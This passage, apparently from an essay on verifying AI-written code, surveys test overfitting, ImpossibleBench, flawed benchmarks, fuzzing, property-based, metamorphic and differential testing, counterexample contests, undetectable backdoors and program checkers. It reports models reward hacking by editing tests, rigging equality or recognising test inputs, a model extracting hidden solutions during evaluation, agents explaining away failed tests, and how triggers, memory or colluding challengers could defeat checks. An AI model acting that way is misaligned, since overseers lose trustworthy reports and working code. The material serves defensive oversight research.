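|---|---|---|
| Description only | 23.6% | 15.5–24.4% |
| All tests | 54.7% | 37.2–54.7% |
| All tests, told not to use them | 56.8% | 37.8–56.8% |
| Half the tests | 42.6% | 29.1–42.6% |
| Half the tests, told not to use them | 39.9% | 27.0–40.5% |

The instruction changed the code but made almost no difference to the scores. Phi-4's programs became much more like the ones it wrote without seeing any tests, yet they passed just as often. An overseer therefore can't rely on such an instruction, or on code that looks unaffected by the tests.

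These scores do not show how much of the improvement was real. No hidden tests were left to check the programs when a model was given all the tests. When a model was given half, a program counted only if it also passed the hidden half, so some of what the model learned from the visible tests must have carried over. For example, the visible tests may have shown the required output format where the description was vague.

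Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* by scoring programs only on inputs the model has not seen. On 378 short tasks, Qwen3.8-27B, the best of their five models at following examples, passed 70.9% when given only a description and 79.5% when also given up to three correct examples. It passed only 47.4% when the examples had the same inputs but wrong outputs. Code that special-cased the wrong examples would still have worked on other inputs, so the drop suggests that the model often changed the program's general behaviour to fit the examples, even though they contradicted the description.

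In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues used descriptions that allow two different rules. "Remove duplicates from a list", for instance, leaves open whether to keep the original order or sort the result. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the output was 3, 1, 2 in one set of examples and 1, 2, 3 in the other. They wrote 120 such pairs of tasks, showed the model three examples of one rule or the other, and tested the two resulting programs on 30 new inputs. A model succeeded on a pair only if both programs followed their rules on every new input.

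Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 65.8% of the pairs, and the two weakest models on 11.1%. When the description stated the rule in words, Qwen3.8-27B wrote both programs correctly every time, so its failures came from not inferring the rule from the examples. A few examples can fit more than one rule, just as sums of numbers below 57 fit both addition and quus.

### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

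It is usually hard to tell from the score whether a program solves the task or special-cases the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by changing the tests so that they contradict the task description. In some tasks it changes one expected value, and in others it adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A correct program must then fail, so any program that passes violates the specification. The model writing the program can read and edit the tests, but it is told not to change them and to stop and report any that are wrong.

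GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the altered problems with one wrong value. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) counts 86 of the 103 problems as having only simple equality checks, so special-casing wouldn't have been difficult there. A program could pass by returning the wrong value the test expected for the altered input.

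The models passed in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They returned an object that the program had defined as equal to whatever the test compared it with.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, and changed the answer on a later call.
- They recognised the test's input and returned the answer it expected.

An overseer can prevent the first by running her own copy of the tests. The other three are part of the program, so she would receive them with it.

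Small changes to the set-up sometimes had large effects on how often models passed contradictory tests. On the puzzles, a strict instruction to stop and report bad tests lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, where the instruction was already strict, letting GPT-5 hand the task to a human lowered its pass rate from 54% to 9%. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised it on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

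The 76% comes from tasks that an honest program cannot pass, so it does not estimate how often GPT-5 special-cases ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more special-casing on tasks whose original versions were easier. The published rates for SWE-bench are approximate, because some of the altered tasks were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests because the alteration had broken the test file.

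*CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding and other kinds of work, finds that current frontier models still have a strong tendency to cheat. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recorded its highest cheating rate for any publicly tested model when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating how long a task, in human working time, the model could handle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

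### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs. TACO's tests rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs, compared with about 4% for HardTests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one set of automated checks, of which 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and only 2 caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

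SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for such problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of them that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks:

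- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the human fix that the description did not mention. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One description covered a single issue, but the human fix, and therefore the tests, covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

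That makes about 82 flawed tasks, so good solutions can be expected to pass on at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

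The best score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the automated count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that were too weak explain some of these passes, but the automated review found only about 30 tasks with that flaw. On the others, the model met demands that the description had left out or contradicted. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code or learned them in training.

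Tests that reject some correct programs deprive an overseer of programs she could have used, and they can also be unsafe. Developers who train or select models on such tests favour models that can guess what the tests require over models that follow the description. Making tests stricter can make this worse. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 53 of the new test sets wrongly required details of the human fix.

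### Withheld tests and how they wear out

If the overseer draws new tests after the program is finished, they are again an independent sample and the 3/n bound applies. The gap between the program's scores on the old and new tests also shows how closely it was fitted to the old ones. The leap-year function with a table of 300 answers would score 100% on the years its author saw and about 76% on new ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses this kind of gap to measure cheating. It plants a shortcut in the data that AI agents can see but not in the withheld data, then compares the agents' scores on the two sets.

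In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at ordinary ones. The overseer could instead show some tests and withhold others. Liang and colleagues' results suggest withholding the tests that are best at finding errors. They compared sets of three tests that caught 92.3% and 62.0% of a collection of faulty programs. Showing a model the better set instead of the worse one changed its success rate by between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points, although for one model the benefit could be as large as 5 points. Nearly all the faulty programs were artificial variants of correct ones, so the gap between the sets may be different for real mistakes.

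Withheld tests also have to be inaccessible to the program. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

Withheld tests become less reliable as the overseer reuses them, at a rate that depends on what she reveals. If she says only "pass" or "fail" and the developer submits k versions until one passes, the bound is again about (3 + ln k)/n, which rises only slowly with k. But if she reveals each failing input and its right answer, the developer can add a special case for it. After at most 100 rounds, a program can pass all of a set of 100 tests and still be wrong on almost every other input.

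Publishing tests can make them less reliable, even if the model gets no feedback from them. SWE-bench does not show its tests to the model, but the projects, their fixes and their tests are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix when given only the task's identifier. In another task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

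OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, and it pays for some private ones. Random generators such as Csmith and YARPGen avoid the problem by producing new programs on each run, which no developer could have seen beforehand. A developer could still tune a compiler to the kinds of program a generator produces, but could not pass the tests by storing the answers.

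## Searching for inputs on which a program fails

Unlike random testing, a directed search uses knowledge of the task or the results of earlier tests to pick inputs on which the program is more likely to be wrong. The leap-year function that checks only whether the year divides by 4 is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it takes about 133 random tests on average to expose the error. A tester who knows that century years are difficult and tries only those will get a wrong answer three times out of four.

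A failure proves that the program is wrong, however the tester found it, but a search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose another leap-year function gives the right answer for 300 century years drawn at random. The 3/n rule puts its failure rate on century years below 1%, but gives no bound on its failure rate for the other 99% of years.

Using earlier results to choose new tests creates a further problem, because the tests are no longer independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this adaptive bias. Ecologists face it when they find a rare plant and then search the ground around it, which makes the plant look more common than it is. They can correct for this by giving less weight to finds that their search plan was more likely to include. The paper proposes developing similar corrections for testing tools.

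### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Many fuzzers, such as AFL, record which parts of the code each input reaches and use this to guide the search:

1. Start with a few ordinary inputs.
2. Pick one and change it at random.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the input reaches new code, keep it as a starting point for further changes.
5. Repeat, and report every input that crashes the program.

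Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with four particular bytes. A random input begins with them about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code, and the fuzzer keeps the input that did so. The fuzzer then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, if it changes the right byte each time. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, a partly correct input runs no new code, and the odds are again one in 4.3 billion.

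Fuzzing looks for inputs that make a program crash. A program should hardly ever crash on any input, so a tester can usually count a crash as a failure without knowing the right output. This makes fuzzing easy to apply to almost any software. Lee and Böhme report in *When Should We Stop Testing?* that by August 2023 the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had found 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects.

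A fuzzer does not notice wrong answers that cause no crash, so it could run the faulty leap-year function for years without reporting a bug. Tests can also run all of a program's code and still miss bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, added random programs from their generator, Csmith, to the existing test suites of two compilers. The random programs hardly increased the amount of compiler code the tests covered, but they exposed bugs that the suites had missed.

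A fuzzer also can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable. A branch that has never run might therefore contain a hidden trigger or be leftover code that can never run. An author can also write a trigger as arithmetic, with no branch of its own.

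The Good-Turing estimate can give the chance that the next input reaches new code, but it can be badly wrong when testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of the program. The number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of reaching new code becomes 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one of these blocks. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%.

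A test compared the old and new estimates on SQLite, a database program, using a fuzzer that does not learn from its results. A tester who wanted to stop when the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 should have stopped after 6.4 minutes. She would have stopped after 355.9 minutes using the old estimate and after 7.2 minutes using the new one.

Estimates for coverage-guided fuzzers are much worse. One existing method underestimated the probability by a factor of at least 100 for all eight programs in the study, which could make a tester stop far too early. Lee and Böhme's own method overestimated it by a factor of about 33 on average, which wastes time but is safer.

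### Property-based testing

An overseer who doesn't know the right output may still know properties that every right output has. For example, a sorted list has the same length as the original, and its elements are in order. In property-based testing, she writes these properties as a short program and describes the permitted inputs. A tool then generates inputs and looks for one whose output violates a property.

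The properties replace the oracle, so any wrong output that satisfies them passes. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a faulty sorting function might return 1, 1, 1, which has the right length and is in order. The overseer can rule this out by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Only the right answer has all these properties, but for most tasks no one has a list this short and complete.

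AI agents can propose properties by reading a program's code and documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 do this for 100 Python packages. The agent wrote the tests, ran them, and decided which failures to report as bugs. One property it proposed was that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, should never return negative samples from a certain probability distribution. Rounding errors sometimes made the samples negative, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

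The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42 to 70%). They would have reported 32% of the sample to the maintainers. They also had the model rank all the reports, and 18 of the 21 with the highest score were valid.

They put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, but they drew their sample of 50 from the top 80% of reports, ranked by an earlier score. If the remaining fifth were all false alarms, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. People also found the reports hard to judge, and the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing them.

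Some false alarms came from properties that were not part of the specification. The agent assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years when it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. An overseer who relies on an agent's properties needs some way to check whether the program is supposed to have them, since the agent infers what the program should do partly from the program itself.

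### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares the outputs of two or more runs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but she knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. She can run the program on 1.3 and on π − 1.3, and if the answers differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

*Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a later posting of the paper that introduced the method, describes building new tests from ones the program has apparently passed. The tester uses an input, its output and a relation to choose another input that might expose an error the original test missed. This works without an oracle, but the tester has to know enough about the subject to find a relation.

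Because the relation replaces the oracle, the test misses errors that preserve the relation. A program that returns sin(5x) instead of sin(x) satisfies the relation above for every x. It also satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), so adding that relation would not help. Even comparing the output for π/6 with the known value of 0.5 would miss the mistake, because sin(5π/6) is also 0.5. A test at π/4 exposes it, because the program returns about −0.707 instead of 0.707.

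A tester also has to check a relation on the right inputs. If a sine program is wrong at a single value of x, she will notice only if one of her two runs uses that value.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two or more programs for the same task on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the specification allows only one answer and the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. With three or more programs, the tester can guess which are wrong by taking a vote among the outputs.

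Yang and colleagues used this method with Csmith for three years and reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. For example, a version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

The method works only if each test program has one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose results are undefined and 52 more for which a compiler may choose between options. Csmith has to avoid generating programs whose output depends on any of these, because correct compilers could produce different outputs. This is why it adds safety checks to arithmetic, although the checks can hide bugs.

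Differential testing uses other programs' outputs in place of known correct answers, so it misses any mistake that all the programs share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but related compilers can. In *The problem with differential testing*, Cuoq (2013) wrote a program that multiplies numbers in two ways, one rounding once and the other twice, and prints every case in which the results differ. It should have printed a long list, but it printed nothing when compiled with either GCC or Clang, because both compilers had made it compare a number with itself. Both appeared to use parts of LLVM, so a single bug may have caused both failures.

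### Compiler fuzzers written by AI systems

Language models can write test programs directly, but they are slow and often produce invalid ones. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, report that only 37% of the C programs from one such tool, Fuzz4All, were valid. Fuzz4All produced about 16,000 valid programs a day, compared with about a million a night for Csmith, and found no miscompilations in C compilers.

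Ni and Li had a model write more than half a million small functions based on code from 146 open-source projects. An ordinary program then checked these functions and combined them into large test programs without using the model again. The test programs exposed 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations.

A model can also write the fuzzer. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, describes testing ptxas, a closed-source compiler for Nvidia's graphics processors. AI systems wrote a fuzzer that generated random programs and checked whether compiling them changed what they did. In three days, it found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later the total was about 80. Some of these probably share a cause. A few months earlier, Lebar had spent several weeks with an older model on a similar fuzzer for part of LLVM and found five bugs.

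Lebar never read the new fuzzer's code. The 80 failures can be verified without reading it, because anyone can run those programs and see the wrong results. If the fuzzer had found nothing, the unread code would matter a great deal, since a broken fuzzer that generated only trivial programs would find nothing too. The AI systems also changed the fuzzer after each discovery so that it would stop triggering the same bug. A later run without failures would therefore have skipped inputs on which the compiler was already known to fail.

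When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had groups of 50 agents read LLVM's source code instead. They reported a bug about every four minutes and cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. The bugs were less serious on average, and because the reports relied on the agents' judgement, some were false alarms. But one was a serious error in how LLVM handles data shared between parts of a running program, which would have been very hard to find by fuzzing.

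### Skill at writing programs and skill at testing them

A model that writes good programs does not necessarily write good tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite-element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. For each task, each model made five attempts at writing a program and five at writing tests, without running any code.

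Hamdi and colleagues scored the tests by joint test success. Each task had a correct reference program and one or more faulty ones. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. The score for an attempt was the share of its tests that succeeded. They averaged these scores over the five attempts and then over the 17 tasks.

| Model | Correct programs | Joint test success |
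|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing programs, but about half its tests either rejected the correct program or accepted a faulty one. A test fails if it accepts even one faulty program, so this result does not mean the tests missed half of all faults. The scores also depend on which faulty programs the researchers chose.

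Agents that could run and revise their code still submitted wrong programs. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong submissions and had AI models classify what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks. Their main findings, with some submissions counted more than once, were:

- In 73.1%, the tests left out relevant cases. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.
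- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program could also satisfy.
- In 28.5%, the program and its tests shared a mistake, such as the same misreading of a material parameter.
- In 12.0%, the agent changed a test or explained away its result instead of correcting the program.

These percentages cover only wrong submissions, so they don't show how often such checks fail overall. The three AI judges agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

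Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a separate agent, which wrote its tests from the task description and could run each program but not read its source code. Only this agent could approve a program for submission. In one case, Fable's program matched a known solution almost exactly, but Astra found that shifting the whole boundary of an object did not shift its interior by the same amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it.

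When Astra wrote programs and Fable tested them, 6 of 85 approved programs were wrong, compared with 10 of 85 when the models swapped roles. Both arrangements did better than either model had done in a single attempt without running code. But the researchers did not try either model alone with the same tools and budget, so the improvement may not come from separating the roles.

### Contests for counterexamples

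An overseer can also turn testing into a contest in which one AI system claims that a program is correct and another earns a reward for finding an input that shows the claim is false. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) formalizes such a claim as a set of conditions H and a proposition P. The claim is true if P(x) holds for every input x that satisfies H(x), so a counterexample is an input that satisfies H but not P.

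For the leap-year function, H might require the input to be a whole number from 1 to 100,000, and P might require the function's answer to be right. If the challenger submits 1900, the overseer checks that it is in the range, runs the function and works out the right answer. She needs an oracle for only that one input and does not need to trust the challenger. But she can't confirm a counterexample outside the evaluable range, such as a dangerous argument on which the challenger claims the human-answer predictor is wrong.

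If the challenger submits nothing, the program may be correct. The challenger may also have failed to find a counterexample, or found one and kept quiet. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the program is wrong, and that the challenger would expose a wrong program with probability d. After silence, the chance that it is wrong is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

If d is 90%, this is about 2.4%. If d is 50%, it is about 11%, and if d is zero, it remains 20%.

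The overseer can estimate d by including programs with planted faults in the contest and counting how many the challenger exposes. The estimate applies to real faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. A challenger that cooperates with the program's author and can tell planted faults from real ones could expose only the planted ones.

Developers have used similar contests in training. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, and rewards the tester when the programs fail. It keeps the two models separate because a single model in both roles could write easy tests for its own programs. On a combined measure of test quality, a 3-billion-parameter tester trained this way scored 15.29, slightly above the 14.72 of a 7-billion-parameter model without this training.

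*ATGen* (2025) trains a tester on increasingly subtle faults. Another model supplies programs that pass the tester's current test but are wrong. The method does not simply ask for faulty programs, because the tester might then learn to recognise artificial mistakes instead of realistic ones. This training may raise d for honest errors, but it guarantees nothing about faults that an author has deliberately made hard to find.

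### Triggers that no feasible search can find

Suppose an adder of two 64-bit numbers is wrong on exactly one of its 2^128 possible inputs. The probability that a trillion random tests include that input is at most

10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−27,

or about 3 in 10^27. The adder will almost certainly pass them all.

Choosing each test based on earlier outputs does not help if the author picked the failing input at random. Every output is the correct sum until a test hits that input, so the outputs only rule out inputs the tester has already tried. Any trillion different inputs have the same 3 in 10^27 chance of including the failing one. A tester can improve on this only by using something besides the outputs, such as the code or knowledge of how the author chose the failing input.

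A program can also have a hidden trigger that works on many inputs. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can plant a trigger that lets them change its output on almost any input by altering that input slightly. Even a tester who can query both this model and the original, which has no trigger, cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ.

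The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that standard cryptography is secure. It shows that such triggers are possible, not that they are common, and it does not apply to honest mistakes, which nobody designed to be hard to find. It also covers only testers who query the model. An overseer who has the program itself can examine its internal structure, although obfuscation can make that difficult too.

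## Checking each answer when it is produced

An overseer can run a program on each input as it comes up, check the result, and use the answer only if it passes. She then doesn't have to predict how the program will behave or which inputs people will use. If a 64-bit adder gives a wrong sum for only one pair of numbers, no feasible search can find that pair, but a reliable check would catch the error if the pair ever came up.

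Checking each answer helps only if the check is easier to trust than the program. It adds little for a program that adds numbers, because the simplest way to check a sum is to add the numbers again. But for many harder tasks, confirming an answer takes much less work than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 and 97 work takes a single multiplication.

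### Program checkers

UC Davis' *Lecture 10* credits the idea of a program checker to the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who developed the theory with Sampath Kannan. A checker for a function f is a program C that receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute f. C can run P on x and on other inputs, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, C accepts its answer on x with high probability.
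- If P is wrong on x, C rejects its answer on x with high probability.

These probabilities come from random choices that C makes while it runs, not from a distribution of inputs. The guarantee therefore holds for every x, including one picked by an attacker. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) notes that C may accept or reject if P is right on x but wrong on some other input. Acceptance is therefore evidence only about x, and rejection is evidence only that P is wrong on some input, not necessarily x.

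A useful checker has to be simpler or faster than any known way of computing f. A checker that computed f(x) with another program known to be correct would meet the definition, but an overseer who had such a program would usually not need P.

### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication has such a checker. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n×n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster way to check whether a matrix C is the product AB:

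1. Draw a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). There are four possible choices of r.

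| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Half the choices expose the error, and this is the worst case for matrices of any size. The matrix D = AB − C contains the errors in C, so if C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. If every number in r except the one in position j stays fixed, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row of D by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that result zero. At least half of all choices of r therefore expose the error.

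A correct matrix product always passes, while the probability that a wrong one passes 20 independent rounds is at most 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications, so 20 rounds on 1,000×1,000 matrices take at most 60 million, compared with a billion for ordinary matrix multiplication.

The overseer must draw r after the program has returned C. If the program's author could predict that r would be (1, 0), the program could return any errors in the second column of C and still pass the check. Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, has the same weakness because it always divides by 9. It replaces each number with its remainder after that division. For 23 × 47 = 1,081, the remainders of 23 and 47 are 5 and 2. Their product, 10, has remainder 1, which matches the remainder of 1,081. But 1,801 also has remainder 1, so the check would miss an answer with those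 two digits swapped.

McConnell and colleagues show that dividing by a random prime instead of 9 solves this problem. The wrong answer 1,801 is off by 720, whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Any other prime exposes the error, so a prime drawn at random from the 25 below 100 misses it 12% of the time. Larger numbers need a larger range of primes to ensure that no error is divisible by most of them.

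### Certificates

Freivalds' test uses only the program's ordinary output. An overseer can often check an answer more easily if the program also returns a certificate, extra output that a simpler program can use to confirm that the answer is right. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm that returns certificates a certifying algorithm.

Take the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is 18. A certifying algorithm returns 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms two facts:

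- 18 divides both 252 and 198.
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the program had returned 6 instead, it could not have supplied a valid certificate, because every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The overseer does not need to know how the program found 4 and −5, or why such numbers always exist.

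Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, adopted certificates after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One of LEDA's programs decides whether a graph (a set of points joined by links) is planar, which means it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the code contained a mistake that took them several days to find.

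The program already returned an embedding for each planar graph, which describes how to draw it without crossings. Its developers changed it to justify a "no" as well, by returning a part of the graph that has one of two patterns that can't be drawn that way. The program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. A LEDA program for finding the largest set of pairs in a graph has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The overseer still has to trust the checker and whatever runs it, but people can read 26 lines carefully or prove them correct.

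McConnell and colleagues warn that the checker must use the original input. A sorting program that can alter the input list could delete a difficult element and then return the rest in sorted order. The overseer can guard against this by keeping her own copy of the original list.

A certificate may also rely on a condition that the checker does not test. Suppose a program searches for 40 in a list that is supposed to be in increasing order. To show that 40 is missing, it can point to two neighbouring entries, such as 37 and 44. These prove it if the list is in order, but checking the order would take much longer than the search did. Without that check, the certificate proves only that either 40 is missing or the list is out of order.

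### Self-testing and self-correction

Some functions have enough structure that a program's answers on random inputs can be used to correct its answer on a particular input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed methods for doing this, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises them. These methods can reach any level of confidence short of certainty.

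Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x) = 7x, where x runs from 0 to 999 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. This function is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The overseer can test P for this property without knowing any right answers. She draws x and y at random, runs P on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that rarely fails this test agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs.

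The program might compute the wrong linear function, since a program that computes 8x also passes. To rule this out, the overseer can check that P(r + 1) − P(r) is 7 for random values of r.

Now suppose P is right on at least 99% of inputs, but has a hidden trigger at 123 and returns 0 there instead of 861. To find f(123), the overseer never runs P on 123. She draws a random number r, such as 400, and uses the fact that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r):

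P(523) − P(400) = 661 − 800 = −139, which is 861 when only the last three digits count.

Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, so P is wrong on each of them with probability at most 1%. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time. If the overseer does this three times with new values of r and takes the majority answer, at least two attempts must fail for her to get a wrong answer. The probability of that is at most

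3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

With five attempts, it falls to about 0.008%.

Unlike a bound from random testing, these figures hold for every x, because P receives only random inputs no matter which x people need an answer for. The trigger at 123 therefore matters no more than an error at any other one of the 1,000 inputs.

The guarantee requires P to be a fixed function without memory. The numbers 523 and 400 are each random, but their difference reveals that x is 123. A program that stored the first number could work out x when it received the second, recognise it as the trigger and return a wrong answer. Two copies of the program could do the same if they could communicate. A program that counted its runs could also answer correctly during the tests and wrongly afterwards. The overseer therefore has to restart P from the same stored copy for each run and cut it off from the clock,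 the network and any shared files. Freivalds' test and the certificate for the greatest common divisor do not need these precautions, because they would reject a wrong answer however the program produced it.

### Finite checks that settle every input

A limited number of checks is sometimes enough to confirm every answer a program will ever give, but only if the overseer restricts what kind of program she accepts.

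A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison looks at the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. By the 0-1 principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will correctly sort every list of numbers. A network with 16 positions can therefore be checked with 65,536 tests, instead of one for each of the roughly 21 trillion possible orders of 16 different numbers.

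Suppose a sorting network compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, putting the smaller number first each time. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then into 2, 1, 3, which is wrong because 2 comes before 1. Replacing every number that is at least 2 with a 1, and every smaller number with a 0, turns the input into 1, 1, 0 and the output into 1, 0, 1, which is also wrong. The same kind of replacement works for any failure, because a comparison that puts the smaller of two numbers first also puts a 0 before a 1. Any network that fails on some list must therefore fail on a list of 0s and 1s. The example network sorts the other seven three-item lists of 0s and 1s correctly, so a tester who skipped 1, 1, 0 would miss the error.

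The principle does not apply to sorting programs in general. An ordinary program could sort every list of 0s and 1s and still fail on any list containing 48,731. The overseer should therefore ask for the list of positions to compare and run the comparisons with a short program of her own.

Methods for multiplying matrices can have a similar format. Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices, instead of the usual eight. Each of the seven multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B, and adding or subtracting the results gives the entries of the product. Write a₁₂ for the entry of A in row 1 and column 2, and so on. The top-right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and Strassen's method computes it as

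a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The two middle terms cancel for any numbers, so expanding the brackets once checks this entry for every input. To confirm a whole method for n×n matrices, a checker compares n⁶ coefficients with the definition of the product. There is one coefficient for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result, which makes 64 for 2×2 matrices and 4,096 for 4×4 matrices.

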